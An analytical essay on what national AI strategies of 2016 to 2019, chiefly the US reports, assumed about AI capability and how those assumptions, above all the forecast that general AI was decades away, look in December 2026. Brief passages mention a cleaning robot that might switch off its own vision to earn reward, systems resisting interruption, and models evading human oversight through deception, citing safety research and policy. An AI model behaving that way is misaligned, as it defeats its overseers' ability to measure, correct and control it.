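# What national AI strategies of 2016 to 2019 assumed about AI capability, and how the assumptions aged

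## The strategies and how to read assumptions out of them

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to get it, usually through research funding, training, access to data and changes to regulation. Governments published the first ones between 2016 and 2019. By then deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had brought quick gains in recognising images and speech. Chatbots that could write an essay or a working program were still some years away.

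All of these documents rest on capability assumptions, which are beliefs a policy relies on about what AI will be able to do, and when or how it will get there. Many are unstated. For example, a government that commits ten years of research money to a problem has assumed that nobody will solve it soon, even if no official wrote that down. Identifying these assumptions takes some care, because the word "strategy" covers papers of very different standing, and because officials stated few of their beliefs about AI in a form that later events could contradict.

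### The documents

The United States published first. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, hereafter "the US October report") surveys the technology and makes recommendations to federal agencies. The council's companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016, "the US research plan"), lists priorities for federally funded research. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016, "the US December report") covers jobs and growth and came out a month before the Obama administration left office.

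Under the Trump administration, the council reissued the research plan as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). It kept the 2016 wording of the seven original strategies almost unchanged, put new material in shaded boxes above it, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with industry. A sentence in the 2019 plan may therefore reflect a belief from 2016, and the council warned that some of the older details might be out of date. The update was also one of many strategy documents. The White House's *Key Strategic Documents* lists more than two dozen from 2017 to January 2021, including an executive order and a Defense Department strategy, both from February 2019.

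China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduces the plan as an "aspirational document", which is a reason not to read its goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 as predictions.

Britain produced three kinds of paper. *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017) was an independent review by a professor of computer science and the head of a technology company. In April 2018 the government announced a Sector Deal, an agreement with industry worth about £1 billion, including more than £300 million of newly allocated public money for research (UK government, 2018). A year later, *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (UK government, 2019) estimated that AI could add £232 billion to the economy by 2030. The government has since withdrawn the deal,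 and the page for *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (UK government) now points readers to the industrial strategy of June 2025. The House of Lords report of April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came from a parliamentary committee, which could make recommendations but had no power to commit public money. Ministers replied that June in *AI in the UK* (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, 2018).

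The French mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report in March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a funded programme the same week. Canada, Japan, Germany, the European Union, South Korea and Russia also issued strategies before the end of 2019.

| Document | Date | Issuing body | Status | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US October report | Oct 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Government report with recommendations | No end date; one forecast covers 20 years |
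| US research plan | Oct 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Research priorities for federal agencies | Payoffs in 5 years, 10 years or more |
| US December report | Dec 2016 | Executive Office of the President | Economic analysis with policy proposals | A decade or two for effects on jobs |
| US 2019 update | June 2019 | National Science and Technology Council | Revision of the research plan | As in 2016 |
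| China's 2017 plan | July 2017 | State Council | Government plan with dated targets | 2030, with steps at 2020 and 2025 |
| Hall-Pesenti review | Oct 2017 | Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti | Independent review | No end date |
| UK Sector Deal | Apr 2018 | UK government and the AI industry | Agreement, no longer in force | 2030 for the main economic estimate |
| House of Lords report | Apr 2018 | Select Committee on AI | Parliamentary report, not a strategy | No end date |
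| Villani report (France) | Mar 2018 | Cédric Villani | Advice to the government | No end date |
| Macron's programme (France) | Mar 2018 | President of the Republic | Funded government programme | 2022 |
| Canada: Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | Mar 2017 | Federal government | Funded research programme | Five years |
| Japan: AI Technology Strategy | Mar 2017 | Strategic Council for AI Technology | Government roadmap | About 2030, in three phases |
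| Germany: AI Strategy | Nov 2018 | Federal government | Government strategy | 2025 |
| EU: AI for Europe | Apr 2018 | European Commission | Policy communication | 2020 for the first investment goal |
| South Korea: National Strategy for AI | Dec 2019 | National government | Government strategy | 2030 |
| Russia: National AI Strategy | Oct 2019 | President, by decree | Government strategy | 2030 |

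The strategies' time horizons limit what anyone can conclude today. The 2020, 2022 and 2025 dates have passed, but some horizons extend to 2030, and a strategy that looked twenty years ahead from 2016 runs to 2036.

It also matters whose belief a document records. The subcommittee behind the US October report had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Central Intelligence Agency. It held five public workshops and received 161 written responses to a call for comments. Such a process produces statements that many offices could accept, which probably favours caution and certainly favours wording that nobody needs to retract.

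### What AI could do in 2016

The US documents contain a good deal of evidence about the technology of the day. The most striking figure comes from the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which software identifies what is in a photograph. In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council recorded that the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, against about 5 percent for humans on the same measure. The fall is well supported, but the comparison with people is less so. For human performance, the council's research plan cites a 2014 blog post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy about competing against a neural network himself, which is weak evidence for a claim about people in general.

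The council also listed the years in which AI first surpassed human performance at particular tasks: chess in 1997, the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Atari video games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and the board game Go in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The council inferred that the pace of such milestones appeared to be increasing. Fourteen years separated the first two entries, while the last five spanned only five years, but six hand-picked successes cannot establish a rate because the apparent pace depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

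In medicine, AI still performed worse than people. In a 2016 test of detecting breast cancer in lymph node images, the best AI system made errors in 7.5 percent of cases and a pathologist in 3.5 percent. Combining the two reduced the error rate to 0.5 percent. Officials could conclude either that machines would soon catch up or that people and machines would continue to work best together, and they could not determine which was right from the error rates alone.

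Most of these systems learned from examples that people had labelled. In the council's example, a company building a detector of fraudulent log-ins collects past log-in attempts and labels each as fraudulent or genuine. Engineers set some of these examples aside and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it fits the rest. They then use the set-aside examples to test whether the model also works on new cases. Labelling took a lot of work. The council noted in the US research plan that image recognition relied on people labelling thousands of examples, while most humans can learn from only a few. Most machine vision systems also still had trouble with cluttered scenes of overlapping objects, which are easy for a child.

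The US October report also described stranger failures, in which a trained model identifies, with high confidence, a specific object in an image that looks like random noise to a person. Machine translation had become usable only in the previous several years and was "by no means fully fluent". Engineers usually could not extract a simple explanation of why a trained model worked, because it often had hundreds of millions of parameters.

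So officials had seen fast progress on separate tasks, each of which took a lot of human preparation. They saw much the same thing three years later. The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 update described the powerful new capabilities since 2016 as "primarily ML [machine learning] applications to well-defined tasks" and gave genetics, radio spectrum and medical images as examples.

### Five kinds of statement

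Officials expressed beliefs about AI in at least five ways, and a fair reader cannot mark them all by the same rule.

Explicit forecasts are the easiest assumptions to assess because they specify an outcome and sometimes a date and a probability. For example, the National Science and Technology Council judged that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. The council called it "very unlikely" within the next 20 years, a window that closes in 2036, so any verdict before then is provisional unless general AI has already arrived. Even then, a single outcome can't quite refute a probability, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But we can ask whether the forecaster had good grounds for the probability and whether others with the same evidence did better. Some forecasts are too loose to be of much use. In the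 December report, the Executive Office of the President relayed researchers' estimates that between 9 and 47 percent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two, a range wide enough to include people who disagreed almost completely.

A stated planning assumption is something the drafters took as given so they could get on with the plan. They did not argue for it, so it would be harsh to grade it as a considered prediction. It is better to ask whether it turned out to be true and how much of the plan depended on it.

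A scope exclusion leaves a kind of AI out of a strategy, which treats it as irrelevant for the strategy's lifetime. One way to test an exclusion is to check whether that kind of AI became relevant before the strategy expired. In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council set aside the worry that machines might one day far outstrip human intelligence, which in its view "should have little impact on current policy". The council reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. A critic therefore has to show that the policies should have differed, and an early arrival of powerful AI would not by itself settle that. The exclusion was also partial, since the council still wanted research on longer-term capabilities.

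Not every gap in scope is an exclusion in this sense. The US research plan left out jobs and the economy, but it called the subject critically important and referred readers to work by the White House's economists. The omission reflects a division of labour between offices and implies nothing about what AI can do.

A target is a result that a government undertakes to achieve by a date. Setting one implies that somebody thought the result feasible, though perhaps only just, since governments also set targets to push people. In China's 2017 plan, as DigiChina translated it, the State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion RMB by 2020. Its goal for 2025 was that "AI with autonomous learning ability achieves breakthroughs in many areas". Statisticians can check the industry figure once they agree on what counts as core. The 2025 goal reflects a belief about what AI will be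 able to do, but there is no agreed way to count breakthroughs. The more measurable a target is, the less it tends to reveal about capability. An industry can hit a revenue figure with ordinary technology, or miss it because of a recession. Some targets reveal nothing about AI's abilities, such as the UK government's promise to fund 1,000 new PhDs in AI, which needed only students, supervisors and money.

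An omission is the weakest evidence of the five. It may mean that officials thought something impossible, that they had never heard of it, or that another ministry was responsible for it. Hindsight also makes omissions look worse than they were. It would be unreasonable to fault a 2016 strategy for not mentioning large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and can then perform many tasks), because the systems that made them famous did not yet exist. An omission should count only if the document's purpose required the topic and informed people were already raising it at the time.

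### The US research plan's list of assumptions

The US research plan is unusual in having a paragraph that sets out its five assumptions about the future of AI. The right-hand column below gives the sort of outcome that would have counted against each.

| Assumption of October 2016 | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| AI will grow in sophistication and ubiquity, thanks to research investment by government and industry | Research stalls, or use of AI stops spreading |
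| AI's impact on society will increase, including on employment, education, public safety, national security and economic growth | The effects level off or shrink |
| Industry investment in AI will grow | Companies hold their spending flat or cut it |
| Industry will underfund some important areas of research | Companies fund every important area adequately |
| Demand for AI experts will grow in industry, academia and government | Demand stays flat or falls |

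Four of the five assumptions give a direction, the one on underfunding predicts only that a gap will persist, and none gives a rate. If industry investment starts at 100, it reaches about 163 after ten years of 5 percent annual growth and 102,400 if it doubles every year. Either path fits the assumption that investment will grow, but a government that expected one and got the other would have almost everything else in its plan wrong. The assumption that AI will become more sophisticated has the same problem, and sophistication has no unit of measurement. That assumption would hold if image recognition got slightly better each year, and also if AI took over scientific research.

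The five assumptions had some content, because they in effect predicted that the AI boom would not collapse. AI had been through slumps before, as the council acknowledged in the October report, and another would have proved several of the five wrong at once. The prediction was correct, though it was a very safe one to make.

Only the first of the five assumptions is about what AI would be able to do. The rest concern money, society and the labour market. The drafters could have been more specific about capability. They had noted that image recognition needed thousands of labelled examples, so they might have assumed, say, that by 2021 a system would learn a new category of object from ten examples as accurately as the systems of 2016 did from thousands. That assumption has a date, a measure and a starting point, so it could have failed, and the agencies would have learned something from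 its failure or early success.

The lack of rates mattered for policy. A doctorate takes around five years, so a government that expects demand for experts to double in two years needs a different policy, perhaps immigration or retraining, from one that expects it to double in twenty. The drafters did not choose between the two and instead recommended a study of the AI research workforce.

Most of the plan's policy depends on the assumption about underfunding. The National Science and Technology Council chose research priorities that industry was unlikely to address, so the case for federal spending would have been much weaker if companies had gone on to fund everything that mattered. But this assumption is also the one whose wording best protects it from being disproved, because "some" areas can always be found, and people can always dispute which are "important" and how much money is "sufficient".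 The way to test it is to check what companies later spent on each research area the council named.

The list commits to little, seemingly because the paragraph served mainly to explain why the government should have a research plan, and a general direction was enough for that. Its only reference is a July 2016 speech by Jason Furman, then chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The introduction to the US 2019 update does not repeat the list, but the reason is unclear. The assumptions may have been rejected or considered too obvious to print, or the opening may simply have been rewritten.

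### Later yardsticks

Four later dates serve as yardsticks for what officials believed between 2016 and 2019:

- May 2020: the company OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model that can attempt many different tasks from instructions or a few examples in ordinary text.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that puts such a model in front of the general public.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early public reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers.
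- December 2026: leading models act as agents on software jobs that would occupy a skilled person for a day or longer, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades.

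## The forecast that general AI was decades away

In late 2016 the US government published its forecast about general AI in four places, with slightly different wording in each.

In the main text of the October report, the National Science and Technology Council described a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and said its own Committee on Technology agreed. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, who signed the cover letter, thought it "very unlikely" that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence" matching or surpassing that of humans within 20 years.

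Ten weeks later Holdren and Smith, with three colleagues, signed the letter that opens the Executive Office of the President's December report on jobs. The sentence about general AI is almost identical, but "very unlikely" has become "unlikely". This may have been only an editor's tidying, but taken literally it is a big change. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets the vocabulary US intelligence analysts use for probabilities, defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent. Holdren and Smith gave no percentages and probably did not have that scale in mind, but a reader who used it would have thought the odds had more than doubled since October.

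The US research plan came out alongside the October report through NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on information technology. The plan stated that there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed general AI was still decades away. The October report, by contrast, claimed a consensus. The plan was more accurate, because the council's own footnote to the October report gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now, and 2030 was only 14 years away.

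### The case for a long wait

The council did not set its argument out in steps, but four premises appear in the October report and its footnotes:

- Success at narrow tasks does not extend to general ability.
- Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI, and had made little headway.
- Earlier forecasts about AI had been far too optimistic.
- Experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away.

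The premise about narrow tasks accurately described the systems of 2016. The council explained that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so engineers could not generalise a single solution. NITRD pointed out that even the champion programs at *Jeopardy!* and Go could do nothing else without a lot of re-engineering.

However, this supports the forecast only if engineers would keep building AI one task at a time, which the council did not argue. There was already some evidence against that assumption. Engineers still trained a separate network for each task, but a single family of methods, deep learning, was spreading and was behind the best systems for images, speech and Go. Four years later, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks with one network.

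Decades of little headway justify a forecast of slow progress only if conditions stay the same. The research plan contains a counterexample. The neural networks of the 1960s could solve only very simple problems. They became useful on hard problems after computers could do many calculations in parallel and researchers had adapted the algorithms. Someone who applied the council's reasoning to neural networks in 2005 would have seen some forty years of modest results and expected more of the same, a few years before neural networks became the dominant method in image recognition. Most ideas that disappoint for decades go on disappointing, and nobody could be sure in 2016 that general AI would be different, so the council had reason to think it would probably not arrive soon. But the record of failure could not establish a minimum wait.

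The council's main example of over-optimism was Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, when in fact it took 40 years. Early predictions about machine translation were also far too optimistic. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

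This history mainly shows that people forecast AI badly, and bad forecasts can be too late as well as too early. It is also a good reason to distrust anyone who announced in 2016 that general AI was imminent. Simon's wait was four times as long as he expected. If the earliest expert date, 2030, were off by the same factor, the 14-year wait would become 56 years and general AI would arrive in 2072. The same correction would have failed badly for image recognition, where, as the council noted, the pace of improvement after 2010 surprised the experts. The council also cited a large review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. The council's own forecast looked twenty years ahead, and it did not explain why this one should be more reliable.

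MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a selection of the responses to the government's call for comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, responding for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought such systems were decades away and might never come. Obama also told the magazine *Wired* that general AI might take "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". So there was a majority view that general AI was decades away, although the council also cited a survey in which half the researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds by 2040.

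The majority view added little independent support, though, because the experts were presumably looking at the same narrow systems, failed attempts and embarrassing history as the council. Professional bodies also had a motive for caution. Koenig warned that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment and then a backlash against AI research.

The premises together justified a low probability that general AI would arrive in the next ten years or so, but not the phrase "at least decades", which rules out a short route that nobody had yet found. Leading researchers told the council that they saw "no clear path toward General AI", but that is evidence for a long wait only if the path to a new technology usually becomes visible long before the technology arrives.

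### Whether the forecast mattered for policy

The council also argued that the right near-to-medium-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. If that was right, an error in the forecast would hardly matter. In the council's view, officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It thought it prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence, but didn't think such concerns should be the main driver of policy.

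This argument is good in form. A government does not need to forecast when general AI will arrive if it would adopt the same policies either way, but the argument depends on whether those policies really would be the same.

Nearly all of the 23 recommendations in the council's October 2016 report, on subjects such as open data, ethics teaching and air traffic control, make sense whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The safety problems of simple and advanced systems also overlapped. The council took several from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so might learn to switch off its own vision. Both kinds of system could have this fault, so research on it would be useful in either case.

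At that point, the people most worried about advanced AI were also asking mainly for research. In the responses MIRI selected, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed work on four topics, including how to oversee a system when human feedback is sparse and how to keep it from resisting interruption. MIRI called the October report "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research.

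This is the best reply to anyone who accuses the council of ignoring the problem. Its companion plan went further than a general endorsement. NITRD wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and called for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe:

- designs that monitor whether a system still behaves as its designers originally intended
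- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system could infer what its users value
- sets of values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

A government that dismissed the fears entirely would hardly have paid for the last of these.

In 2023 Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute to test the most capable AI models. In October of that year President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Governments would probably not have adopted such measures if they had been sure that fears of superintelligence were baseless.

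A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen or break into a bank is dangerous even if it is not superintelligent and has no aims of its own, so tests for that kind of help fit the council's argument well. But Biden's order also covered models that might evade human control through deception, and a government has little reason to look for that unless it takes at least part of the older fear seriously. The British debate has moved the same way. In a January 2026 exchange published by Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The minister answered that existing regulators would go on overseeing AI, but with the institute's findings to inform them. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing on loss of control in response to a question about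 the same warning.

In fairness to the council, it spoke only of the near-to-medium term, and 2023 was seven years later. But the policies are the same under both views only while very capable AI remains far away. The argument therefore depended on a timeline, although it seemed to avoid the need for one, and the council did not say when the policies would start to differ.

The "almost" in "almost exactly" is also important, because even if 22 of the 23 recommendations were right on either view, the remaining one could matter more than all the others. For example, the council recommended that industry keep the government informed about its general progress, including whether important milestones were likely soon. Voluntary updates are enough if the fears are baseless, but otherwise the government may need a legal right to inspect models and people who know how to do it, both of which take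 years to put in place. The council thought it plausible that machine intelligence would keep growing gradually even after it passed the human level, which would leave time for this. But it offered that as one possibility among others, so it could not count on having the time.

### Germany, Britain, France and Russia

Other governments said less about when general AI would come. Several left it out of their strategies without making any forecast, while Russia made it a research goal but set no date.

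The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) is the clearest in excluding "strong" AI from its scope. It defines strong AI as having intellectual capabilities equal to or greater than those of humans, and "weak" AI as focused on solving specific problems. The strategy is oriented to the weak approach. Its definitions give no date for strong AI and do not call it impossible.

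The exclusion held up reasonably well on its own terms. The government planned to spend around €3 billion through 2025, and by the end of that year few people would have said that machines matched humans in every area. The five fields it listed under the "weak" approach included machine-based proofs and the analysis of language, where AI later made some of its most dramatic progress.

The German definitions had no category for a system that was broad but still below the human level. A chatbot that can draft a contract, explain a poem and correct a program is not focused on a specific problem, and in 2022 it was not the intellectual equal of a human either. Systems of this kind arrived while the strategy was in force. Because the strategy was meant for specific applications, it was not designed to deal with the questions they raised, such as who is responsible when a system has no particular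 purpose.

In Britain, the House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and then put them aside. It concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane", though still pressing. This was a judgement about priorities and included no date. But when the House debated the report in November 2018, one speaker recalled a remark by Lord Rees, the astronomer, that it would be rash to predict the next 20 years. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records the debate.

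In France, Villani concentrated on four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. This focus suits specialised AI, but it is weak evidence of what Villani expected from general AI, because a government would want better hospitals and trains whatever it expected from general AI.

Russia took the opposite approach to Germany and made strong AI a stated aim of basic research. President Putin's decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) classes existing machine learning as "weak" AI, able to solve only highly specialised problems. It defines strong AI as able to solve varied problems and adapt to changing conditions as a person does, and warns that achieving it might have negative as well as positive consequences. The decree sets goals for 2024 and 2030 on scientific papers, microprocessors, data and education, but none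 for strong AI. This omission suggests that officials did not know when to expect strong AI, or did not want to be held to a date.

| Document | Treatment of general or strong AI | Forecast of when | Place in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US October report | Sees a "broad chasm" between it and narrow AI | At least decades; "very unlikely" within 20 years | Little effect on current policy, some long-term research |
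| House of Lords report | Puts more mundane risks first | None | Largely left out |
| German strategy | Defines it, then chooses the "weak" approach | None | Left out |
| Russian strategy | Makes it an aim of basic research | None | Included |

Of these documents, only the US one contains a forecast that events can contradict. A critic of the German government or the Lords committee has to show that they should have covered general AI, rather than that they got the date wrong.

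### The forecast in December 2026

The period covered by the US forecast began in October 2016, so about half of it has passed. For most of the first eight years, the forecast seemed likely to hold. Even ChatGPT, which could handle a wide range of tasks, often failed at problems that required several steps of careful reasoning.

Reasoning models changed that. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 model by rewarding it when the steps it wrote out led to a good result. Over many attempts, the model learned to break problems into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

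Companies then used such models as agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The research organisation METR measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

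Models have also become good at parts of AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

The most striking results are in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> arithmetic operations and no fewer. Decades of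 human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026). AI was also used that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

These cases were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

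People who accept all of these results still disagree about whether this is general AI, mostly because they read the definition differently. The National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as "apparently intelligent behavior" at least as advanced as a person's across "the full range of cognitive tasks". Because the definition concerns behaviour, the common objection that a model is not conscious or does not really understand what it is doing does not apply, but the definition is unclear in other ways.

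It does not specify which person. A model that proves new theorems is far better than a typical adult at mathematics, but may still be worse than a good specialist at some other job. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from AI comparable to an unskilled person up to superintelligence. Two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it general AI, because they have different levels in mind.

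"The full range" is also very demanding if it means every cognitive task, because a system with one lasting weakness wouldn't qualify. A sceptic can fairly say that METR's results come largely from software, that 27 hours is short compared with a year-long project, and that most employers want someone who succeeds more than half the time. The usual answer is that no human covers the full range either. A mathematician who can check the matrix proof probably can't run a murder trial or compose a decent symphony, so every person would fail a test that required specialist skill at everything.

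The cover letter sets a lower bar than the main text. It refers to "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to" that of humans, which does not require parity at every task, so there is already a respectable case that AI has met it. The case is weaker under the main text's stricter definition. METR found that models were still improving on tasks that are hard to score, which make up a large part of what people do at work.

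Some politicians still repeat something close to the 2016 view. In February 2026 Lord Ranger of Northwood told the House of Lords that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). He was treating general AI as the same thing as the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Doing so tends to produce later forecasts, because a machine could match people at every task without setting off runaway growth.

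The US forecast has therefore not clearly failed, but it has lost most of its support. Within a few years, engineers made the headway that had been missing for decades and found a way to make one system do many kinds of task. Holdren and Smith correctly predicted in the same sentence that machines would reach and exceed human performance on more and more tasks. It was also reasonable to give general AI a low probability on the evidence of 2016, but the evidence of December 2026 no longer justifies calling it "very unlikely" by 2036.

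A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times METR's 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a rough calculation has models reaching tasks of that length in the autumn of 2028. They would take until October 2036 only if the doubling time rose to about 19 months, more than five times what it is now. The trend might well slow down, and a year-long software project is only one kind of cognitive task, but the window doesn't close for almost ten years.

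## How the official forecasts compared with those of experts and dissenters

The US government would deserve little blame for a wrong forecast if it had passed on what most AI researchers believed in 2016. Surveys give a rough picture of those beliefs. Most researchers did expect a long wait, especially North Americans, but as a group they were less sure of it than Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" suggested.

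### The survey in the council's footnotes

The National Science and Technology Council cited only one survey result, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, which it took from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers asked four groups of experts by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

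| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |

The sample leans towards believers in general AI. People who wanted the field to return to building it supplied 42 percent of the replies, more than any other group. Without them the headline year would have been later, since the other groups gave 2048 or 2050. About two thirds of respondents had attended a conference that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents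 were leading experts in AI. He asked a broader set of specialists nearly the same question, and the median answers were 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists.

Some sceptics also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three answers. These did not point to a later date, but three answers are too few to show whether the missing responses would have changed the result. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

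The survey's definition is also easier to satisfy than the council's. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical worker and still do worse than a person at some of "the full range of cognitive tasks" in the council's definition. The council ignored this difference when it reported the result as one about "human-level General AI". It called the predictions "highly uncertain", however, and thought such surveys useful mainly when researchers repeat them often enough to see opinion change.

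### What even odds by 2040 imply for 2036

Holdren and Smith's 20 years end in 2036, a year for which Müller and Bostrom published no figure. We can work one out by assuming that the chance of arrival is the same in every year from 2016, as long as it has not happened yet:

- Call that yearly chance p. Even odds by 2040, 24 years later, mean that (1 − p)<sup>24</sup> = 0.5, so p is about 2.85 percent.
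- The chance of no arrival in the first 20 years is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>, which equals 0.5<sup>20/24</sup>, or about 0.56.
- The chance of arrival by 2036 is therefore about 44 percent.

On the intelligence analysts' scale, that is near the top of "unlikely" and more than twice the 20 percent at which "very unlikely" stops.

The constant rate is a simplification, and other curves give somewhat lower results. If the yearly chance starts at zero in 2016 and rises steadily, the figure for 2036 is 38 percent. A straight line between the respondents' 10 percent mark in 2022 and their 50 percent mark in 2040 gives 41 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts of such surveys have to choose both how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves, so the last digit of these figures is not reliable.

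But no plausible curve brings the probability for 2036 down to 20 percent. The probability would then have to rise by 30 percentage points in the four years to 2040, after rising by an average of one point a year over the previous twenty. A bell curve that steep would have its 10 percent mark in about 2034 and its 90 percent mark in about 2046, whereas the respondents put those marks at 2022 and 2075.

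The council could reasonably have set aside the general-AI enthusiasts and used only the most-cited authors, which lowers the figure for 2036 to about 33 percent at a constant rate. It could also have argued that its own definition was harder to meet, or that surveys of this kind deserve no weight. It made none of these arguments. Perhaps the drafters read 2040 as the date when experts expected general AI to arrive. Since 2040 was 24 years away, "at least decades" would then seem a fair paraphrase. But the respondents placed half of the probability before their median year, so it cannot serve as the earliest date.

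### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

A better survey existed by then, but its results were not yet public. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, as the council's subcommittee was starting work, 352 of them replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and respondents differed only slightly from non-respondents in seniority, citations and country of origin.

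Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly than Müller and Bostrom, requiring that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average of their respondents' probability curves gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, by 2061.

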